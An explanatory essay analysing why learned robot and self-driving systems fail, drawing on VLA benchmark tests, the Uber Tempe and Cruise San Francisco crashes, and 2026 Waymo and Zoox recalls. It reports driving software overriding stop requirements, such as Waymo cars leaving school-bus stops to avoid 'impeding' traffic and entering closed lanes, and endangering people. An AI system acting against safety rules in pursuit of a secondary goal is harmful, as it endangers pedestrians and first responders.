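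The models apparently use vision to guide familiar movements but don't reliably use it to find an object in a new place. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. Models that were simply replaying fixed movements should have kept working, unless the black frames themselves disrupted them. When only the main camera was blacked out and the robot's wrist camera still worked, three models succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials.

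This type of error doesn't fit clearly into any of the three sources. The arm may move well, and the encoder may have registered the object's new position, but the model still repeats what it learned in training. This resembles giving the usual number of legs for an altered animal, which offers some support for the single-cause view. It also differs from the results in INT-ACT, where most of the VLAs usually approached the right object and then mishandled it. Narrower training might explain the difference, because LIBERO's standard recordings do little to teach a model that objects can be elsewhere.

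Fei and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after different changes.

| Change | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 |

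Training on more varied recordings almost eliminated the errors from unfamiliar camera positions but left most of the errors from unfamiliar starting poses. An unfamiliar pose requires a different movement even if the scene is unchanged, so the contrast suggests that motor errors need a separate fix. But the new recordings may have varied the camera more thoroughly than the pose, which might explain the difference. Marcus could also reply that the extra data merely covered more camera positions, and that the model still handles unfamiliar ones poorly.

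Fei and colleagues also tested two changes at once. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability $s_0$ in the original scene, $s_1$ after one change and $s_2$ after another. If each change reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, success with both changes should be

$$s_{12} = \frac{s_1 s_2}{s_0}.$$

In an earlier test, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time in the original scenes, 59.7 per cent with a changed camera and 37.2 per cent with a changed starting pose. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed about 23 per cent of the time with both. When the researchers tested pairs of changes, the results were consistently worse than independence predicts. This counts against completely separate faults, but it doesn't prove that they have one cause. A robot that starts in an awkward pose has to correct its movement as it goes, and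 a shifted camera makes those corrections harder.

Newer models cope better with changed starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a training method that gives more weight to prediction errors that bear on the robot's actions. The resulting model completed 96.2 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with a changed starting pose and 87.8 per cent of all tasks, about two points more than $\pi_{0.5}$ overall. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to current robots. But the method did not solve the problems caused by changes in viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects. Fei and colleagues found the opposite pattern, as their varied recordings helped far more with changes in viewpoint than with changes in starting pose. The contrast suggests that these failures have at least partly separate causes, although the new method also improved results with reworded instructions and noisy images.

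## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crashes of 2023

Researchers can't repeat a road crash with one thing changed, as they can a robot trial, and several things usually go wrong together in a crash. Investigators therefore rely on the vehicle's log. The public records of three crashes are detailed enough to compare what the sensors detected with what the software inferred. In each crash, engineers' decisions may have mattered as much as any weakness in what the software had learned.

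### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator at the wheel who was supposed to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, examined the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and tracked her until impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

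| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
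| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and was left with only one, which isn't enough to calculate a speed or direction.

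The woman was about 3 metres from the central kerb when the radar first detected her, and in the right-hand lane when the car hit her. The lane widths imply that she walked at 1.3 to 2 metres per second. So by 4.2 seconds before impact, she had moved two or three metres across the road, which a vehicle keeping to its lane would not do. A tracker that had kept her earlier positions could have detected this movement even if it had misclassified her.

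The software again treated her as stationary 1.5 seconds before impact, and the car planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

According to the NTSB, the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still use a person's speed to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Rarity does not easily explain this omission, because Uber used motorized dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

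### The delay before braking

When the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. If the danger remained after the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

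Those limits affected what counted as unavoidable. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber's limit was 7 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 27 metres. The police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road, which gives about 21 metres.

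This calculation ignores the time brakes take to reach full force. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up nearly 2 metres, so the car would probably still have hit her if she had been standing still, but at far less than the actual 39 mph. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, reaching the maximum would have taken $7/5 = 1.4$ seconds, longer than the time left before the crash.

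An attentive person would probably have avoided the crash. In a later test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer had an easier task, driving at 5 mph and knowing what to look for, but half that distance would have been enough to stop from 44 mph. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

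The strongest evidence that a single change would have prevented the death comes from Volvo's simulations of the car's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

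Leaving the Volvo system on would have reduced the harm without correcting any of the errors in Uber's software, whether in perception or in common sense.

### The back of a bus, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The Robot Report gave the car's speed as about 10 mph. Public accounts differ on what mistake the software made.

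In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings says that Cruise blamed the crash on a model that had predicted where the back of the articulated bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus. She adds that the model rejected lidar data that had correctly detected the bus. She uses the crash to illustrate model drift, in which a model becomes outdated because the world changes after training.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 3 April, describes nearly the opposite mistake. At first, the car perceived both sections of the bus pulling out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* states that the car had recognized that the bus could bend.

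Neither document mentions rejected lidar data. But the company does say that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear, which was in plain view. This is fairly close to Cummings's second claim. Tracking software commonly combines a prediction with a new measurement:

$$\hat{v} = v_{\text{pred}} + K\,(v_{\text{meas}} - v_{\text{pred}}),$$

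where $v_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted speed, $v_{\text{meas}}$ the measured speed and $K$ a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that the software expects the bus to be moving at 15 mph and the lidar measures 5 mph. With $K = 0.9$ the estimate is 6 mph, and with $K = 0.1$ it is 14 mph. If $K$ is 0, the software has rejected the measurement altogether. Many trackers do this deliberately when a measurement is far from the prediction, because it may be noise.

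This is a textbook formula, and Cruise has not said how its software combined the two. The formula shows how Cummings's claim about the lidar could be compatible with Cruise's account. Her claim about the normal bus contradicts that account, and the recall filing is the better source on that point because it gives the sequence of events, while her article cites no document. However, Cruise had an interest in presenting the fault as rare, and the cause field in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the crash contains only "NR", meaning "not reported".

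If Cruise's account is right, the software kept track of a hidden object, which V-JEPA 2 often failed to do. It also had the information that the two sections move together. A person would have used this fact in the other direction and inferred from the slowing rear that the front must have slowed too. If the software had registered the slowing rear, this is a commonsense failure under the convention of classifying errors by the recorded facts. It also resembles the miscounted legs, because an expectation outweighed visible evidence.

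That resemblance would support the single-cause view if a trained network had made the prediction, but Cruise doesn't say whether one did. According to the filing, the fault came from a software release of 12 January 2023, and Cruise installed a fix two days after the crash. A bad rule would fit this timing, but so would a badly trained model that engineers could quickly replace with an earlier version.

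The car was following a city bus that slowed down, which is ordinary traffic. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called the crash unique, according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023), but any crash is unique if described in enough detail. The most likely single remedy is to let the measured movement of the visible part of the bus override the prediction for the hidden part. Cruise said its update would prevent a recurrence but did not describe what it changed.

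### A pedestrian under the car, October 2023

Cruise's most serious crash happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise filed the law firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two reports. The table shows when the main events happened, in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the woman.

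| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | – |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
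| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | rising to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Cruise car had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but its software did not consider that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. When it finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified obstacle in the road. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent said the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. But by Koopman's reading, Exponent also said that the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane was a contributing factor.

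According to Exponent, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had started to brake when she entered its lane. It started braking about half a second later, and in that time it covered two-thirds of the distance to her. Few people could have reacted within 0.78 seconds. But a person who saw the Nissan hit her a few feet away would have had nearly three seconds' warning, and Koopman notes that some drivers would have braked or swerved.

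The car might also have been further back if it had sped up less. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman objects to speeding up on the basis of that prediction, since California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. If the car had stopped accelerating when she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away, instead of 6.6, when she came back into it. From 13.5 mph, even with the same half-second delay, it could have stopped in about 7 metres. This rough calculation assumes moderately hard braking and that nothing else changed, but it suggests that a more cautious rule would have prevented the second collision without any improvement in perception.

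### Why the car moved again

The dragging had a different immediate cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on this crash, filed on 2 November, explains that the software chose what the car did after a collision based on the collision's type and apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over to get out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The software wrongly identified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

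The woman was so close to the front of the car that its body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, which contributed to the mistake. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Then a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software registered the wheel slip as a fault and slowed the car to a stop, without recognizing that someone was trapped. If the car had not stopped for the fault, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. An error about the car's position on its map also contributed to its moving.

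Misidentifying the impact and failing to classify the legs were perception failures. But a human driver wouldn't have needed to know which part of the car had hit her to know to stop. According to Exponent's report, which Koopman quotes, an attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The car had recorded a collision, and it had just braked for an obstacle that its software treated as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. Failing to infer from those two facts that it might have hit someone was a commonsense failure.

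The simplest change would have been to keep the car still after any collision until someone had checked around and beneath it. The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Waiting would have prevented the dragging even if the car had completely misidentified the impact. Cruise instead updated the collision detection software, and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was.

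Of the two repairs, better collision detection helps only when it identifies the type of collision correctly, whereas a rule to wait doesn't depend on that. However, stationary robotaxis block roads, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier blockages may have influenced the design. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles with the old software. The old rule could look reasonable if one considers only how rare such crashes are and not how severe.

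These findings rely heavily on evidence from a company that was trying to regain its permits. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the events as favourably as possible, and Exponent's has many redactions. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The recall filing says that the Nissan threw the woman onto the ground in front of the Cruise car, while the remote staff described her as landing on the Cruise car's bonnet. If the remote staff were right, the filing is too narrow in describing the defect as a problem with pedestrians "positioned low on the ground".

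### Choices written by engineers

A learned model in a car may supply an estimate, such as a 2 per cent chance that a person is in the way. Engineers then decide what the car should do with it. If $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of failing to brake for a person and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of braking for nothing, the car should brake when the probability $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

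If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake when it estimates the chance of hitting someone at more than about 0.1 per cent. A car that estimates a 2 per cent chance should therefore brake, but if the engineers set the threshold at 5 per cent, it will drive on, even though its learned model is equally good.

Uber's one-second pause was a choice of this kind, as were its decisions to discard an object's history when its label changed and not to brake hard if that would only soften a collision. Cruise's rule about pulling over was another. Exponent found no hardware or software faults in the October crash, so the car evidently did what its design allowed. Learned models may well have caused the changing labels in Tempe and the loss of tracking in San Francisco, since a body thrown by a car must be rare in training data. These parts of the crashes best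 fit Marcus's account.

People who hold either the single-cause or the separate-causes view tend to overlook engineering choices, because they look for weaknesses in what a system can perceive or infer. Repair tests can also fail to reveal these choices. If researchers replayed the Tempe log with the woman correctly labeled "pedestrian" from the start, the software would keep her history and could predict her path, so the crash would count as a perception failure. But keeping her history despite the wrong labels might also have worked, and then the same crash would count as a fault in a rule.

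One objection is that engineers write such rules to compensate for weak learned models. Uber wouldn't have needed a pause if its perception software had given few false alarms, so the pause isn't entirely independent of the weakness Marcus describes. The objection applies less well to the other choices. A car doesn't need better perception to wait after a collision, and discarding an object's history makes unreliable labels more dangerous.

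The crashes also raise a problem for Marcus's remedy, because explicit rules were part of what failed. The rule that a car should pull over after a side impact works only if the software identifies the impact correctly, and it fails in situations its writers did not foresee. Cruise staff called tracking the woman through the first collision an "insane hypothetical". People who write rules can overlook cases, just as training data can omit them. Marcus could reply that these were bad rules and that a more abstract one, such as "don't run into big things", would have worked. But in Tempe the software had recognized an object in the car's path and still held off braking because of another rule.

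After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept objects' histories when their labels changed, and let the software predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It then simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. In the simulation, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before, which prevented the collision. But the new version combined better recognition with new rules, so the result doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. To find out, Uber would have had to rerun the same log with the old, changing labels and only the rule about tracking history corrected.

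## The Waymo and Zoox recalls of 2026

The public record of the 2026 driverless-car failures is much less detailed than that of the Tempe crash, for which investigators published the software's classifications second by second. A recall filing may be only four pages long and contain no sensor data. The company fills in an NHTSA form with fields for the defect, the sequence of events, the cause and the remedy, and in several 2026 filings the cause field is empty. These recalls rarely take cars off the road, because robotaxi companies own their fleets and can usually update the software remotely.

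### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One, number 26E087000, concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) recounts from the filing. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

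An earlier crash report from Waymo, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision. The exact day is blacked out, but the month and circumstances match. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin, Texas, at 10.01 a.m. The westbound Waymo car stopped at the intersection and, "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". One of the officers had directed a southbound car to go. The Waymo car slowed to give way, but the southbound car hit its front right side. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing.

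At least three explanations fit these events, and each implies a different repair.

| Explanation | What the log would show once traffic hid the officer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failed memory | The officer, or the order to stop, disappears from the record | Keep hidden officers and their orders on record |
| Failed inference | The officer and the signal stay on record, but the software treats the order as over | Treat an order to stop as binding until an officer cancels it |
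| Written rule | The order stays on record, but a rule lets the car go after a set time or when the way looks clear | Change the rule |

AutoSpies favours failed memory, and writes that the car apparently forgot the order once it lost sight of the officer. That would be a failure of object permanence, similar to the Tempe car's loss of the woman's earlier positions. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, described a similar risk in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which says its cars could lose track of a pedestrian or cyclist right beside them at low speed. But the only evidence for this explanation in Waymo's case is the timing, which the other two explanations also predict.

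A car could also keep the officer and the order in memory and still have a commonsense failure if it missed what the order implies. People know that an order to stop remains in force when a bus passes between them and the officer. They can also infer that an officer who stops traffic on one road is probably letting traffic through on another, so somebody may be coming even if the intersection looks empty.

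The case for a written rule comes from another Waymo recall, in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the system to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. If the software determined that the car might be in the way, it "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle", in Waymo's words, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The cars had detected the bus and responded correctly at first, but the goal of not holding it up then overrode the goal of staying stopped. A similar preference for clearing the road could have made the car in Austin move.

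Waymo's explanation for the school buses may be incomplete. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five more violations after the company updated the software in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Either the update did not fully remove the software's tendency to get out of the way, or something else was also making the cars set off.

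It can also be hard to tell whether a car failed to make an inference or followed a written rule. If an engineer wrote a rule that an officer's signal applies only while the officer is visible, the engineer missed the everyday consequence and the car followed the rule. As with the utility pole's damage score, the crash is evidence of a weakness in learned models only if a trained network produced the behaviour.

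Waymo's engineers could narrow down the cause by replaying the log with the officer kept in view, but having him lower his arm and turn to face the other road. The car should stay where it is if its only problem is memory, but move off if it treats an order as lasting only as long as the gesture. They could also vary how long the traffic hides him. If the car always set off after the same delay, a timer would be the likely cause.

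The car may also never have detected the order. In the Austin crash report, Waymo mentioned officers directing traffic but no signal to its own car. A car that stops for crossing traffic and goes when the traffic clears would have behaved the same way. Waymo later said the car had followed an officer's directions, which is more specific and probably right. But stopping at the right moment is weak evidence that the car understood the officer, just as answering "four" for an ordinary dog is weak evidence that a model counted the dog's legs.

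This also limits what earlier tests can show. Hawkins (2024) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* that an independent review had found that Waymo's cars could respond to hand signals from traffic police. But a car can pass a test of that ability and still set off too early when something hides the officer.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the two recalls were meant "to strengthen" how the cars handle closed lanes and intersections with manual traffic control. In that statement, Waymo did not say whether the software still had the officer on its list of objects, how long he was out of view, or what the update changed.

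The other vehicle came from behind an obstruction. Under any of these explanations, a rule against entering an intersection when the car can't see part of the crossing road would probably have prevented the crash, even if the car didn't understand what the officer wanted. But the rule would also make the car block intersections often, the kind of behaviour that Waymo's priority-vehicle feature was supposed to reduce.

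### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

The second recall of 19 November, number 26E086000, covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already tried to fix a closely related problem in June.

In the June recall, Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars drove into freeway construction zones: they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. Not recognizing the zone is a perception failure, but a car can misjudge which hazard matters more even if it has detected every cone. Waymo did not say how many incidents each reason explained. In Phoenix in April, its cars had not recognized ramp closure signs, which points to a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane, and Waymo again gave both reasons, joined by "and/or".

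CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of one incident that month. He said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Those cues would have been hard for a person to miss, but a passenger can't tell which of them the software had recorded.

The June update addressed both reasons. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it keeps cars away from planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more scope to help. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

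The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide a few days later and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

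Marcus would expect an update of this kind to fail at the next unfamiliar layout. The same pattern could also arise if a later software release undid part of the fix, or if Waymo drove many more freeway miles in October than in May. Waymo's statements don't show which of these happened. Because the June update changed both recognition and priorities, the later failures also don't show which of the two was still at fault.

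Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents, but that record is compatible with a collision risk of nearly one in four for each incursion. If each incursion independently had a probability $q$ of causing a collision, the chance of none in 11 would be $(1-q)^{11}$, which stays above 5 per cent for any $q$ up to about 24 per cent.

The frequency of the error is just as uncertain. Waymo reported over half a million trips a week in May. At that rate, its cars would make nearly three million trips between 1 October and 9 November, or about 260,000 for each incident. Most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane, so the share of closed lanes that the cars handled correctly would be more informative. Waymo's public statements do not include that figure.

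Another incident that contributed to California's decision is the clearest commonsense failure among these cases. Highway police sometimes create a gap in traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that crews can clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. A Waymo car caught behind such a rolling roadblock tried to pass it and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The car must have detected the police vehicle to try to drive around it, but evidently did not treat it as a signal to stay behind.

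Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says his first rolling roadblock confused him too, but he slowed down and stayed behind it because a police car swerving with its lights on probably didn't want to be passed. He argues that driving is as much social behaviour as rule-following, and that companies will have to solve such situations one at a time as they come up. This is close to Marcus's complaint about outliers, although Hogan is more optimistic and expects the cars to improve "recall by recall". The closed-lane incidents returned after June, which suggests that some situations will need more than one recall.

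### Floodwater and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater, which swept it into Salado Creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". On these facts, this looks like a commonsense failure, because a driver who thinks a road may be impassable should stop. But "potentially" suggests that the software was uncertain. A camera or lidar can detect the surface of water without measuring its depth, and human drivers misjudge floods too. If the software put the chance of deep water at a few per cent,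 the error may have been that engineers set the threshold for stopping too high.

Waymo's description of the defect supports that reading. It limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where the cars might slow down but not stop. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the software may have been balancing that risk against the danger of the water. A system with no understanding of what floodwater does should fail on slow streets too. WPXI reports that Waymo cars drove onto a flooded street in Austin and stalled, which is some evidence that this also happened.

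Waymo's immediate response was to restrict where its cars could go in bad weather and change their maps to keep them away from fast roads likely to flood. It did not change how the cars interpret water. The restrictions protect the cars whether the weakness lies in perception, inference or a threshold, but only where Waymo foresees the flood. NHTSA replied that the company still had to describe a permanent remedy in an amended report. Waymo did not disclose in its filing what probability or depth would make a car stop.

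Zoox's recall followed something closer to a pure perception failure. On 20 June, one of its empty robotaxis came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox described the defect in its 105 cars as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

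Smoke is hard to classify as an object because it has no fixed edge and a car can drive through it. Driving software often filters out lidar reflections from rain, spray and exhaust so that cars don't brake for them. If Zoox's software discarded the smoke for the same reason, the car missed it because engineers had reasonably designed the software to ignore things that look similar. A person who saw thick smoke across a road would also infer that there was probably a fire, and that firefighters may be on foot nearby even if none were visible. Better smoke detection would not enable the car to make those inferences, but they might be unnecessary if the car stopped whenever it detected heavy smoke.

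Zoox took interim steps to keep its cars away from active fires and planned an update to improve both detection and response. It said it had investigated the root cause but left the field for the cause blank. The filing therefore doesn't show whether the sensors missed the smoke, the software filtered it out, or the car drove on even though the planner had the information.

### Whether emergency scenes are edge cases

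Zoox also wrote that it had experienced no other event of this kind. The Straits Times paraphrased Waymo as attributing its closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances". Engineers call such situations edge cases, meaning rare combinations of conditions at the limits of what a system was designed for.

The regulator had already rejected this defence. On 8 July 2026, the day Zoox filed its recall, NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to all developers of driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a clear pattern of cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognize and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency". The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous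 vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point towards Waymo.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose that one trip in 100,000 encounters an emergency scene (an invented figure). Someone who makes 1,000 car trips a year would encounter one about every 100 years, and could fairly call it rare. A company with half a million trips a week would encounter about five every week. Morrison is right that a company of that size has to expect such scenes, however rare they are on any one trip.

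Morrison's letter only weakly challenges Marcus's theory, because something can be common on the road but scarce in the training data. Flares, smoke and cones are each familiar, but their arrangement differs at almost every scene. Morrison gives no frequencies and had no access to a measure of how well the training data covered these scenes, so his letter can't show whether the failures were outliers in Marcus's sense. It does weaken lack of coverage as an excuse, because if emergency scenes are predictable, developers can record or simulate thousands of them. If cars trained on those recordings still failed at ordinary fires and roadblocks, lack of coverage would also be a poor explanation.

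Morrison also treats failing to detect a scene and failing to respond to it as one deficiency. The difference doesn't matter to a firefighter whose way is blocked, but a test that doesn't distinguish the two failures gives developers little help. NHTSA said in its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun work on performance standards for driverless cars. A test for those standards could easily include a traffic officer who signals a car to stop and then disappears behind a bus.

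### Waymo's crash rates

By Waymo's own calculations, the fleet that made these errors crashes much less than human drivers do. In December 2025, according to BGR, the company claimed 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported Waymo's claim that its cars were 13 times safer than people in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles. This is equivalent to the December figure for pedestrians, since $1 - 1/13 \approx 0.92$. By the autumn, according to Rivers, the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

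Outsiders have difficulty checking such figures. Companies must report driverless-car crashes to NHTSA, including many minor ones, but data on human drivers come mostly from police reports, and people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Researchers have to judge which of Waymo's crashes a human driver would have reported, and they rely on Waymo for much of the mileage data. The unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, which biases the comparison against Waymo. The choice of roads may bias it in Waymo's favour, because the company can withdraw its cars from floods and freeways, which human drivers often can't avoid.

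Moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse the result, however. If Waymo had overstated the human rate of pedestrian crashes twofold, its cars would still have 84 per cent fewer of them than human drivers. Deaths are too rare to support a confident comparison. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about two in 170 million miles.

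A low crash rate is compatible with absurd errors because the rate is an average over everything a car encounters:

$$r = \sum_i f_i\, r_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of miles driven in situations of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the crash rate in those situations. The invented numbers below show how a car can be far worse than people in one type of situation and still be far safer overall.

| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
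|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.99% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Unusual scenes | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |
| All driving | 100% | 4.0 | 0.5 |

In this example, the robotaxi is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver in unusual scenes but has 88 per cent fewer crashes overall. People cause most of their crashes in ordinary traffic, because they are drunk, tired, distracted or speeding. A robotaxi avoids nearly all of these crashes, and it doesn't need to understand police officers to do so.

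Many of the errors also never enter the statistics. The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they don't count as crashes. The collision in Austin damaged two cars but hurt nobody, so it doesn't appear in the injury figures. Readers can learn almost nothing from Waymo's injury record alone about how its cars respond to a traffic officer.

The average also does not show how the errors are distributed. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, it usually affects one car, but Waymo's cars share their software, and on 18 May seven of them drove into closed lanes in the same region. If a crew had been working in their path that night, more than one car could have endangered it. California's regulator barred Waymo's cars from the freeways, where the errors recurred, and let them continue on city streets. It did not have to decide whether the cars are safer than human drivers overall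 to do this.

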